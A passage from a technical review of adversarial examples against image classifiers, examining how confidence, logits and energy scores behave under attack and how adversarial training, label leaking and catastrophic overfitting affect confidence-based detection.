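When Uelwer and colleagues mixed Carlini–Wagner and BIM images, accuracy fell to 67–71%, well below that for either attack alone. This would make sense if Carlini–Wagner images have smaller gaps than clean ones and BIM images have larger gaps, because a single threshold could then separate either attack from clean images, but not both at once. Half of the images in the mixed test were clean and a quarter came from each attack, so a rule that missed every image from one attack and classified the rest correctly would score 75%. A support vector machine, which can learn a region instead of a single cutoff, reached 84–90%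 on the same mixture using all ten class scores. However, it was trained on both attacks, and neither attack was designed to avoid detection.

### Equal confidence with different logits

Once an attack has pushed an input well past the decision boundary, confidence almost stops changing. With two classes, a logit lead of 5 gives a confidence of 0.993, and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995. In 32-bit arithmetic, the confidence rounds to exactly 1 at a lead of about 17. The logits can keep growing after that, but the confidence stays at 1.

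*How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem, 2018) uses a photograph of an arctic fox as its main example. The image classifier ResNet-50 labels the photograph correctly with a confidence of 0.99. It labels three altered versions "radio", each with a confidence of 1, but their radio logits are roughly 100, 500 and 4,000. Among genuine images in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the highest logit was about 52 for any class and about 23 for radio. Ozbulak and co-authors call such altered images over-optimized, because the attack continued long after it had succeeded.

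Attacked images made on VGG-16 fooled another network, ResNet-50, more often as their logits grew, even after VGG-16's confidence in them had reached 100%. But the logits in these experiments are far larger than a typical attack would produce. The attack raised the target logit directly and had no perturbation budget, so the pixels only had to remain valid image values.

Saturation can also mislead in the opposite direction. The same paper describes an attack that raises the logits of two wrong classes together. Neither gets far ahead of the other, so the confidence stays near 0.6 even as both logits climb far above those of the remaining classes. A detector that flags low confidence could catch such an image, because this attack can keep confidence low even when the image is far from its original class.

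### Rejecting logits that are too large

If over-optimized images have unnaturally large logits, a detector can reject large values instead of small ones. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, set a separate upper limit for each class. They collected the winning logits of correctly classified training images and found the 25th and 75th percentiles, Q₁ and Q₃. The limit is

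$$T = Q_3 + k\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

For instance, if the middle half of a class's logits lay between 10 and 14, *k* = 3 would give a limit of 26. This is the usual box-plot rule for outliers. It can be used without assuming a particular shape for the distribution, which differed a lot between classes and between networks.

With *k* = 3, the rule rejected at most 0.07% of genuine images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For the main experiments, Ozbulak and colleagues chose the smallest *k* that rejected no genuine training or test images. This value was between 2.2 and 4.9, depending on the model. The false-alarm rate of zero is therefore a result of how they chose *k* and may not carry over to new images.

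They then used two attacks to make a total of 500 adversarial images per class, and recorded the highest logit they reached. They measured success as the fraction of the range from zero to this maximum that lies above the limit, averaged over classes. It was 26% for MNIST, 68% for CIFAR-10, and between 75% and 89% for three ImageNet networks. The paper presents these figures as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected, which is too generous. A value of 79%, as for ResNet-50, means that the limit is about a fifth of the highest adversarial logit. It doesn't measure how many attacks end above the limit, and any attack that ends below it goes undetected.

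An attacker loses little by stopping earlier. Genuine images often have a confidence of 0.99 with logits below the limit, so an attacked image can too, and can therefore pass both a minimum on confidence and a maximum on logits. Ozbulak and co-authors concede that an attacker who knows the rule can add a cap on the logits, and they propose the rule only as a first check that takes little computation, to be run before other defences.

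### Energy scores

More recent work on the size of the logits usually measures energy, which combines all of them into one number:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{g_k(x)}$$

When one logit is much larger than the rest, the energy is close to the negative of that logit. Energy-based detectors treat inputs with low energy as familiar and reject those with high energy. Unlike confidence, energy doesn't level off as the logits grow.

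The loss that PGD raises works against this. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, write it as the difference of two energies:

$$L(x, y) = E(x, y) - E(x), \qquad E(x, y) = -g_y(x)$$

An attack can raise this loss by lowering the correct class's logit or by lowering the overall energy *E*(*x*). In the panda example, the attack left the panda logit at 2.0 and lowered the energy from −2.42 to −4.14, which accounts for the whole rise in the loss from 0.42 to 2.14. A detector that rejects high-energy inputs would rate the attacked image as more familiar than the clean one.

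Mirza and colleagues found the same pattern in undefended CIFAR-10 networks. Untargeted PGD, which aims for any wrong class, pushed the energy well below that of natural images, and more steps within the same perturbation budget pushed it lower still. A targeted attack, which aims for a chosen class, reverses the sign of the loss, and targeted PGD produced images with higher energy than natural ones. The energies of Carlini–Wagner images completely overlapped those of natural images. That attack depends on the difference between two logits and has no term that directly lowers the overall energy. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, extended the comparison to ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and again found that the energy shift depended on the attack.

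Untargeted PGD on an undefended model produces images with lower energy than natural ones. Mirza and co-authors point out that this makes the attacked images more likely only according to the model. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) starts from the common intuition that adversarial images have high energy because they lie near or outside the edge of the real data, where density is low. They may well lie there, but their energy would be high only if the model's energy tracked the true density of the data, which it does not do under this attack.

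The high energy of targeted attacks gives little protection either, because an attacker can add the energy to the objective. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) did this in *Learning to Verify*, using targeted attacks on undefended networks with a budget of 8/255 and keeping only attacks that reached their target class. The AUROC of the energy score was 0.02 on CIFAR-10, 0.07 on SVHN and 0.01 on STL-10, another set of photographs. When the attack aimed at softmax confidence instead, the AUROC of that score was 0.03, 0.09 and 0.02. So although energy retains information that softmax discards, an attacker can almost completely reverse how either score ranks clean and adversarial inputs. None of the detectors in this comparison rejects inputs because their logits are too large.

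### High confidence and abnormal activations

Going far past the boundary may still make an attack easier to detect from the network's internal activations. Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, built a detector that converts each activation in a late layer to a coarse code, such as on or off, and compares the pattern with stored examples. They found that adversarial images that the classifier put in the wrong class with high confidence tended to have more abnormal patterns and were easier to detect. Images made with DeepFool, an attack that stops just after the label changes, were harder to detect.

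Lu and co-authors added a confidence check to cover the attacks their activation detector missed. On CIFAR-10, the check rejects an image if its second-highest class probability is more than a quarter of its highest. On ImageNet, the threshold is half. An attacker then has to push the image far enough past the decision boundary to pass the confidence check, but not so far that the activations look abnormal.

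The confidence check worked fairly well in Lu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. The classifier's confidence averaged 69–75% on images from adaptive attacks against the activation detector, compared with 95% on clean images. The check rejected 44–63% of the attack images and 7% of the clean ones. For one type of attack, adding the check lowered the share of images that the model misclassified and the detector missed, from 18.7% to 7.3%.

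The check helped much less when paired with a detector that was easier to fool, a small neural network that takes the same classifier's activations as input. Images from two of the four adaptive attacks on that detector had an average confidence of about 96%, slightly higher than that of clean images. The check rejected only 4.0% of the images from one attack and 5.5% from the other, compared with 7.2% of clean images. The trade-off between confidence and normal-looking activations therefore depends on how hard it is to optimize against the activation detector.

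SafetyNet's evidence is also weakest here. Its coarse codes and narrow matching rule leave an attacker almost no gradient to follow, which Lu and co-authors describe as gradient obfuscation. To attack the detector, they had to use a smoothed approximation of it, which they acknowledge can be far off. A failed attack may then mean only that the search was poor, a risk that researchers take much more seriously in later detector evaluations. Vashagh and Razavi-Far directly attacked a simpler activation detector, a logistic classifier whose gradients are easy to follow. Under this attack, its AUROC was 0.03 on CIFAR-10, 0.08 on SVHN and 0.37 on STL-10. Their detector isn't SafetyNet, so this doesn't refute the 2017 result, but it means that an attack can succeed without producing activations that a detector scores as abnormal.

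## What adversarial training does to confidence in deep networks

Adversarial training reversed the order of match scores in Fuzzy ARTMAP, but in deep networks it more often corrects a reversal. PGD tends to make an undefended network more confident than it was on the clean image, whereas most adversarially trained networks are less confident on the images that fool them than on clean ones. Published exceptions include a network trained with ordinary PGD. In these exceptions, the clean images score unusually low, rather than the attacked images scoring unusually high.

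### What the training objective rules out

The inner part of the adversarial training objective is a maximum over every perturbation within the budget. Leaving the image unchanged is one of the options, so the maximum can't be lower than the clean loss:

$$\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\ \ge\ L(\theta, x, y)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the true-class probability, so an attack that finds its exact maximum never gives the true class a higher probability than the clean image does. If the model classifies the clean image correctly and such an attack fails to change the label, the true-class probability is the confidence in both cases, so the attacked image can't score higher than the clean one.

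This holds for every network, however it was trained, and it limits the possible causes of a reversal. One is high confidence in a wrong class. If a wrong class has probability *c*, the true class has at most 1 − *c*, so the loss is at least −ln(1 − *c*). To outscore a clean image with a confidence of 0.95, a successful attack has to raise the loss to at least 3.0, but a loss of 0.92 can be enough if the clean confidence is 0.60. With two classes, this is the earlier 2*m* condition written in terms of the loss. Reversals are therefore easier to produce when a model's clean predictions are unconfident.

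An attack may also miss the maximum and end at an image where the true class is more probable than before.

The choice of images to average can also reverse whether clean or adversarial inputs have higher confidence. For example, a two-class model might classify two clean images with confidences of 0.70 and 0.95, which average 0.825. An attack that shifts both margins by 2.8 flips the label of the first image, with a confidence of 0.88 in the wrong class. The second image keeps its correct label, with a confidence of 0.54. The two attacked images average 0.71, which is lower than the clean average. But if the comparison counts only successful attacks, the adversarial average is 0.88, which is higher. Counting only successes favours images with small clean margins, and the attack pushes those furthest into the wrong class.

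### A limit on confident errors

Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, used similar reasoning to limit how often confident errors can occur. Let $\bar L$ be the worst-case loss averaged over the data. If a wrong class reaches probability *p* anywhere within the budget around an image, the worst-case loss for that image is at least −ln(1 − *p*). If more than a fraction $\bar L/t$ of images had a loss of at least *t*, those images alone would push the average above $\bar L$. This is Markov's inequality, and setting *t* to −ln(1 − *p*) gives

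$$\Pr\left[\text{a wrong class reaches probability } p \text{ within the budget}\right]\ \le\ \frac{\bar L}{-\ln(1-p)}$$

With an average worst-case loss of 0.5, the limit is 0.72 at *p* = 0.5, 0.22 at *p* = 0.9 and 0.11 at *p* = 0.99. So a model that is only moderately good at the training objective may still make many errors under attack, but few can be very confident. Wu and colleagues show that the limit at 0.5 is tight without further assumptions, since all the loss could come from wrong predictions with confidence just above 0.5.

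The result depends on the logarithmic loss, which grows without limit as the true-class probability approaches zero. If training instead minimizes the square of one minus that probability, the upper bound becomes $\bar L/p^2$. As *p* approaches 1, this bound approaches $\bar L$ instead of zero, so the guarantee against very confident errors is much weaker.

$\bar L$ also has to be the average of the true worst-case losses on new images, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. PGD can only underestimate the maximum loss, and losses on training images are usually lower than on new ones. A known error rate gives a lower bound on $\bar L$, because a wrong prediction means a true-class probability of at most 0.5 and so a loss of at least 0.69. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues got 54% of images wrong under their strongest attack, so its average worst-case loss is at least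 0.37 and its limit at *p* = 0.9 is at least 0.16.

The bound doesn't include confidence on clean images, so it can't guarantee that a detector based on a confidence threshold will work. With an average worst-case loss of 0.5, as many as 55% of images could have a nearby input that the network misclassifies with confidence of 0.6 or more. A threshold could still separate those inputs from clean images that score 0.95. But if the clean images score 0.55, the misclassified inputs score higher than the clean ones, and the bound still holds.

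### Rejecting attacked images on CIFAR-10

Wu and colleagues tested their idea on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, whose training budget was about 0.030. They used a modified Carlini–Wagner attack on 300 test images to search within that budget for wrong predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9. They found such predictions for 26 images, compared with 277 for an undefended version of the network.

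They then tested a confidence threshold on 1,000 test images that the network classified correctly. For each image and each wrong label, they ran PGD with ten random starts and 100 steps to maximize that label's predicted probability. They kept the most confident error for each image, so the attack was designed to pass the threshold. The table shows the share of images for which a wrong prediction remained, first without a threshold and then after rejecting predictions with confidence below it.

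| Attack budget | No threshold | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 9% | 3.8% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 26.8% | 16.0% |
| Clean images kept | 100% | 86.7–90.0% | 82.5–86.0% | 72.6–76.5% |

At a budget of 0.010, the 0.90 threshold rejects four out of five wrong predictions and about 13% of clean images. At 0.030, it rejects 14% of wrong predictions and 10% of clean images, which is little better than rejecting images at random. Even at this larger budget, clean images pass more often than successful attacks at all three thresholds. At the 0.99 threshold, for example, 76.5% of clean images pass, compared with 46% of successful attacks.

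Against the undefended network, by contrast, the attack succeeded on 99.3% of images with a budget of only 0.010. Of those errors, 99.6% had a confidence of at least 0.99, compared with 92.6% of clean images. A detector that rejected images below that threshold would therefore reject 7.4% of clean images but only 0.4% of successful attacks.

The rejection experiment casts doubt on the count of 26 out of 300. At a budget of 0.030, PGD found wrong predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 for 29.7% of images, compared with 8.7% for the modified Carlini–Wagner attack. From the 8.7% figure, Wu and colleagues had estimated with 90% certainty that the true rate was at most 18.7%. Their estimate allows for sampling error but assumes that the attack finds every confident error, and the attack evidently missed many. If 29.7% of images have such an error nearby, the average worst-case loss over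 all images is at least 0.68, so the 0.5 in the worked example would be too low for this network at its full training budget.

Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline near 0.030. PGD may have searched only a small neighbourhood of each image during training, leaving confidence unreliable further out. Alternatively, the full budget may be too large, since it allows changes that are almost random noise. They suggest training for correct predictions within about 0.010 and for low confidence beyond that. The decline may also occur partly because the attack pushes more images past the 2*m* point when the budget is larger.

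They also tried to correct wrong predictions instead of rejecting them. Around each attacked image, they searched for the point where the network was most confident in any class, and used that class as the label. This should undo many attacks if confidence reliably marks correct predictions. With a budget of 0.010 for both the attack and the search, the attack changed the predicted labels of 352 of 9,000 images. The search restored the correct label for 94 of them, but it also changed 27 predictions that the attack had left correct to wrong ones. For the other 258 successful attacks, the most confident prediction nearby was still wrong. Confidence was therefore more useful for deciding which predictions to reject than for correcting predictions the attack had changed.

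### Robust and undefended models in pairs

Testing a single network can't establish what adversarial training does in general. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) paired each of 71 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models that resist attacks, with an undefended model of the same architecture. They compared softmax confidence on clean images, PGD images and images from the Square attack, which needs no gradients. The Square attack alters random square patches of the image within the budget until the predicted label changes.

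Under PGD, the undefended models showed the reversal on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with higher average confidence in their wrong predictions than in their correct ones. The robust models were less confident overall, but were still more confident in their correct predictions. Grabinski and colleagues also compared correct predictions on clean images with wrong predictions on attacked images, which is closer to a detector's task. Under PGD, confidence failed completely as a way to tell these apart for the undefended models, but it worked for the robust ones.

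Under the Square attack, the undefended models did almost as well as the robust ones. The paper also gives AUROC values, which measure how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones, for individual networks, including two common architectures.

| Network | Clean | PGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, undefended | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| PreActResNet-18, adversarially trained | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
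| WideResNet-28-10, undefended | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarially trained | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

In this table, the robust models' advantage largely disappears against the Square attack because the undefended models improve. Their AUROC rises from far below 0.5 under PGD to more than 0.8 under Square, while the robust models do at least as well against Square as against PGD. Grabinski and colleagues conclude from the lost advantage that robust models overfit to the attacks in their training, which are mostly gradient attacks like PGD. But familiarity with an attack can't explain the undefended models' rise, since they trained on neither one.

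The stopping rule can explain this result. The Square attack leaves the image near the decision boundary, while PGD continues past it. A better test of overfitting would use an unfamiliar attack that also continues until the wrong class has high confidence.

Their second argument for overfitting is based on accuracy. On the two CIFAR datasets, undefended models classified at least as many Square images correctly as robust models did. On ImageNet, though, robust models were 42–61% accurate under the Square attack, while the undefended model was only 11% accurate. There were only five robust ImageNet models, so this doesn't settle the question, but it makes overfitting less convincing as a general explanation.

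The pairs also differ in more than adversarial training. Some robust models had extra training data that their undefended partners lacked. Some of the undefended partners were poor classifiers, with clean accuracy as low as 76% on CIFAR-10. Architecture also affects confidence. Two architectures had unusually low confidence with and without adversarial training, and were about as confident in their wrong predictions as in their correct ones. Still, the contrast under PGD is so large, and appears in so many models, that these differences are unlikely to explain all of it.

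### Two adversarially trained networks with reversed scores

Some contrary evidence comes from the appendix of *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*. In this paper, Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) propose a way to reduce the resolution of a network's feature maps without the distortion called aliasing. They trained eight networks on CIFAR-10 and compared confidence in correct predictions on clean images with confidence in wrong predictions on attacked images.

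| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Confidence, clean and correct | Confidence, attacked and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| One-step, early stopping | 82.9% | 11.8% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| One-step, FrequencyLowCut pooling | 84.8% | 38.4% | 98.8% | 71.0% |
| PGD | 83.1% | 40.4% | 56.6% | 75.0% |
| Robustness library | 76.4% | 32.1% | 95.2% | 78.9% |
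| AWP | 82.6% | 49.4% | 88.8% | 38.0% |
| MART | 55.5% | 8.6% | 24.4% | 50.2% |
| TRADES | 81.5% | 46.9% | 53.9% | 50.5% |

The last four rows are published variants of adversarial training. MART gives extra weight to images the model misclassifies, TRADES balances clean accuracy against stability under attack, and AWP perturbs the network's weights as well as the inputs during training. The fourth, the Robustness library, is a software package. Five of the seven adversarially trained networks kept the usual order, though TRADES only narrowly. The PGD and MART networks reversed it.

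The MART result is weak evidence about adversarial training in general. This network got only 55% of clean images right, with an average confidence of 24%, where an even split among ten classes would give 10%. Almost any successful attack would produce higher confidence than that. The MART model among the 71 pairs, a wider network trained on additional data, got 87.5% of images right when they were clean and 56% under attack. The first network probably trained badly, and *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* acknowledges that its results may differ from the original ones because of different training settings.

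The PGD network's result is harder to dismiss because its accuracy is normal for an adversarially trained model. Selection might still produce the reversal, since the adversarial figure excludes the 40% of attacked images that the network classified correctly. If the figures are averages, those images would need an average confidence below 0.29 to bring the average over all attacked images below 0.566. That is possible with ten classes, but it would be surprising for images that resisted the attack. Counting only successful attacks therefore probably exaggerates the reversal without being its only cause.

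The reversal in the PGD network comes more from low confidence on clean images than from high confidence on attacked ones. Its wrong predictions on attacked images had a confidence of 75%, which is lower than in the undefended network, the one-step network with early stopping and the Robustness library network. Those three networks kept the usual order, with higher confidence on clean images, because their clean predictions had a confidence of at least 90%, compared with only 56.6% in the PGD network. Similarly, the fall in clean match scores accounted for most of the reversal in Fuzzy ARTMAP. But PGD training doesn't always lower clean confidence this much. Wu and colleagues tested the Mądry network, which was also trained with PGD, and close to 90% of the clean images it classified correctly had a confidence of at least 0.90.

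The reversals in the table may be real, but the table is too uncertain to establish how often adversarial training causes them. It gives one value per network and doesn't report variation between training runs. Its heading names AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, but the accuracy under attack for both one-step networks is the same as the main text reports for PGD, so it is unclear which attack produced the confidence figures. The undefended network's clean confidence of 100.00% is implausibly high for an average but could easily be a median. That network is also more confident on clean inputs than on adversarial ones, unlike the undefended networks in most other tests with PGD.

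### Why clean confidence can fall

The training objective suggests a reason why clean confidence might fall so far. Suppose attacks make images of two classes so similar that, within some group, 60% belong to class A and 40% to class B. If the network gives class A probability *q* throughout the group, its average loss is

$$-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at *q* = 0.6, where it is 0.67. At *q* = 0.95, it is 1.23. So when a network can't avoid errors on attacked images, its loss is lower if it is unsure about them.

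If the network's output changes little within the perturbation budget, it will be about as unsure on clean images as on attacked ones, even though it classifies many more of the clean images correctly. The PGD network in the table was correct on 83% of clean images and 40% of attacked ones, so confidence that matched its accuracy on attacked images would be far too low for clean ones. But the same effect should also lower confidence in wrong predictions on attacked images, so it doesn't explain why that confidence averaged 75%.

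Selective adversarial training, which Cairns and colleagues used for Fuzzy ARTMAP, could make confidence on clean inputs even lower. A deep network trained this way would stop learning from an image once the attack failed, even if the correct class scored only slightly above the next one, whereas ordinary adversarial training would keep raising the true-class probability. The limit on confident errors would also be less useful under selective training, because low loss on the misclassified inputs doesn't ensure low average loss over all inputs.

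### Calibration and newer models

Much of the later research concerns calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model gets 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 right. Calibration on clean images doesn't determine whether clean or attacked images score higher. Squaring every confidence value would change the calibration but not the AUROC, because the images would stay in the same order.

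In the study of 71 pairs, the average calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images was 0.67 for undefended models and 0.19 for robust ones. The 0.67 can't be an ordinary average gap between confidence and accuracy, because that gap can't exceed 0.10 for a model with 95% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.95. The paper's definition includes an adjustable exponent. A large exponent would let the worst-calibrated predictions dominate the result, which could explain the 0.67 but would also make the measure a poor guide to typical predictions.

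A larger study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), found a weak trend in the opposite direction. It examined 326 ImageNet models, including 11 adversarially trained ones with undefended counterparts. The calibration error on clean images was 0.0056 for the undefended models and 0.0068 for the adversarially trained ones, a difference significant only at a loose threshold (p < 0.2). Across all 326 models, robustness to attacks had no significant correlation with calibration error. On a smaller set of models similar to the one used in earlier work, Hesse and colleagues did find that adversarial training improves calibration, so the choice of models seems to explain the disagreement. Calibration error can rise from too much confidence or too little, so these results can't confirm that adversarially trained models are underconfident on clean images.

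Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* that adversarial training mainly corrects overconfident predictions on attacked images and leaves underconfidence largely uncorrected. They use an inverse attack to search for images on which the model is less confident than it should be, then add those images to adversarial training. If low confidence on clean images is why some adversarial inputs score higher than clean ones, raising it could help correct this, provided that confidence in wrong predictions doesn't rise equally.

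The reversal in undefended models also occurs in CLIP, which classifies images by comparing them with short text descriptions. Lu, Tao and colleagues (*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, 2025) found that CLIP was often less uncertain about attacked images than about clean ones, even with an attack budget of 1/255. They then fine-tuned it on attacked images, adding a loss term that keeps its outputs similar for the attacked and clean versions of an image. After this training, the model was more uncertain about attacked images than clean ones, as a detector requires. This agrees with most of the evidence from ordinary classifiers. However, their comparison of training losses reports accuracy but not uncertainty, so it doesn't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the added term.

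Adversarial training of the score alone has been much less successful. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer (2026)* describes experiments with probes, small models that estimate confidence from a larger model's internal activations. The attack changes the estimated confidence but not the answer. For the model Gemma on POPE, a set of questions about which objects an image contains, the probe with the lightest adversarial training had an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. Stronger adversarial training lowered the AUROC on clean images to 0.629 and raised it under attack to 0.385 at best, which is below the chance level of 0.5 and so still a reversal. No probe was both informative on clean images and robust under attack in any of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The experiments left the image encoder unchanged, so the attack could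 still distort the activations that each probe used.

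## Reversals caused by weak attacks during training

An attack that finds the highest loss within its budget can't raise the true-class probability, but a one-step attack often misses that maximum. Training against a one-step attack can change the network so that the attack misses by more. The altered image may then score higher than the clean one in the correct class. Such an attack has failed, unlike PGD on an undefended network, which raises confidence in a wrong class. But a stronger attack can usually still fool the network easily.

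One-step training is popular because it is fast. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (Lin, Yu and Liu, 2024) reports that one pass through CIFAR-10 took 11 seconds with a one-step attack and 59 seconds with ten-step PGD.

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained the image classifier Inception v3 on ImageNet and attacked half of the images in each batch. For one network they used the fast gradient sign method, which requires the true label, and for another they moved each image one step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, without using the true label. The table shows each network's accuracy on clean validation images and under the attack used in its training.

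| Attack in training and testing | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step towards least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

With a budget of 8/255, the first network classified attacked images correctly 12 percentage points more often than clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They think this happens because a single step computed from the true label changes the image so simply and predictably that the network can learn to recognize the change.

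A linear model with two classes shows how a perturbation can contain the label. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the model predicts the sign of *w*·*x*. The attack lowers this score for every +1 image by adding −ε sgn(*w*), and raises it for every −1 image by adding +ε sgn(*w*). The added pattern alone therefore identifies the label. The linear model can't use this, because the pattern always pushes its score the wrong way, whereas a deep network can learn a separate response to the pattern. A deep network's gradients differ from image to image, so the patterns are less uniform, but the ImageNet results suggest that they are regular enough to learn.

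If the attacker uses the predicted label instead, the pattern contains only what the model would have predicted anyway, including its mistakes. Kurakin and colleagues therefore recommend testing with one-step attacks that use the predicted label or another substitute for the true one. But training with the predicted label worked badly. The resulting network classified only 41% of fast gradient sign images correctly at 8/255, compared with 38% for an undefended one. For training, they recommend stepping towards the least likely class or a random one.

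An adversarially trained MNIST classifier from the 2014 work of Goodfellow and colleagues also turned out to leak labels. The leak affected at most 79 of the 10,000 test images, too few to raise accuracy under attack above clean accuracy, which explains why nobody had noticed it.

Label leaking may not require the true label during training. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports it even when the attack didn't use the true label, and attributes it to one-step directions that lower the loss instead of raising it. Some of Kurakin and colleagues' results fit this. A network they trained on steps towards a random class, which don't use the true label, got 73.0% of fast gradient sign images right at a perturbation of 2/255 and 76.5% at the larger 8/255, compared with 76.4% of clean images. The two explanations are compatible, since a network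 that recognizes the pattern and responds with the right class has a low loss on the attacked image.

In these results, the true class received the highest score more often after the attack than before it. The results are accuracies, so they don't show whether average confidence was also higher on attacked images.

Leaking can also distort tests of defences that involve no adversarial training. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) examines defences that correct CLIP's internal features at test time. The usual PGD attack pushes an image away from its true label even if CLIP already misclassified the clean version, so the perturbation adds information about the true class. A defence that counteracts the perturbation may then correct CLIP's original mistake. According to *ReACT-CLIP*, this can raise accuracy under attack above CLIP's clean accuracy, and the published results of two earlier defences, AOM and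 Defend-CLIP, don't correct for it. *ReACT-CLIP* instead attacks only images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly and passes the others to the defence unaltered. Kurakin and colleagues found that leaking vanished with many-step attacks, but this case suggests it can return when a defence works by undoing the perturbation.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step adversarial training didn't make networks robust, even when the attack avoided using the true label. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on one-step attacks towards the least likely class. It classified about 74% of images correctly under that attack at a perturbation size of 8/255, but only 3.0% when the attack took many small steps towards the same class, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network.

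In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter revived one-step training by starting the attack from a random point within the budget. They also reported that with some settings, such as too large a step, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images, and named this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) defines it as a sudden rise in accuracy under the weaker attack used in training, together with a sudden fall under a stronger one. This happens on both training and test images, so the network has overfitted to the attack rather than to the particular images.

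After such a collapse, the network can look almost perfectly robust to its training attack. In *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, Grabinski and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with the fast gradient sign method. It classified 90.8% of clean images correctly, 90.4% under the same one-step attack at 8/255, and 0.2% under PGD with the same perturbation limit.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse more closely by saving a network's weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the direction of the one-step training attack and that of PGD, which is 1 if they agree and 0 if they are unrelated, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. By then the training attack did so little harm that the network was in effect training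 on clean images, which would explain the rise in clean accuracy.

### How a full step can miss the peak

A one-step attack treats the loss as a straight slope:

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x, y)$$

This works if the slope stays roughly constant across the whole budget. If the loss surface curves, the loss can rise at first and then fall, and a full step lands on the far side of the peak. As an invented example, let *s* be the distance along the attack direction in units of 1/255, and let the loss be

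$$L(s) = 0.30 + 0.48s - 0.064s^2$$

With two classes, the loss determines the prediction and its confidence.

| Distance *s* | Loss | True-class probability | Prediction and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0.30 | 0.74 | Correct, 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.37 | Wrong, 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.30 | Wrong, 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.42 | Wrong, 0.58 |
| 8 (full budget) | 0.04 | 0.96 | Correct, 0.96 |

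At the clean image the slope is 0.48, so a straight-line estimate gives a loss of 4.14 after a full step. The actual loss is 0.04, and the attacked image is more confidently correct than the clean one. PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches *s* = 4, where the slope has turned negative, and steps back. It then alternates between 2 and 4, where the prediction is wrong.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found this shape in networks that had collapsed under fast gradient sign training. A new decision boundary had formed along the attack direction, so a small step fooled the network but a full step didn't. Networks trained with a one-step version of DeepFool also collapsed, but there the attack failed because its perturbations had become too short, and no new boundary appeared along its direction.

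Training puts little pressure on the network to remove the hidden peak, because it uses only the end point of each full step. Pan tested how strongly the training loss opposes the collapse by moving in a straight line from a running average of the network's weights, which had stayed robust, to its current weights. After the collapse, accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% along this line, while the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that hardly affect the training loss. This makes it plausible that a network rarely recovers by itself, but it explains less about why the drift begins. Because the comparison starts from averaged weights, it also doesn't rule out that the training loss was lower after the collapse than it was with the ordinary weights just before.

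*Catastrophic overfitting is a bug but also a feature* studies the collapse on altered versions of standard image datasets and traces its onset to an interaction between the structure of the data and the course of adversarial training. The perturbation budget also matters. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli cite experiments in which plain fast gradient sign training collapsed at budgets above 6/255 and the version with a random start collapsed above 9/255.

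### Abnormal adversarial examples

Lin and colleagues studied the training images on which the attack backfires. They call an attacked image abnormal if its loss is lower after the attack step than before it:

$$L(x + \eta + \delta,\ y) < L(x + \eta,\ y)$$

Here η is the random starting perturbation and δ is the step meant to raise the loss. The loss after the step is therefore compared with the loss at the random starting point, which is near but not identical to the clean image. A lower loss means the step made the correct answer more probable.

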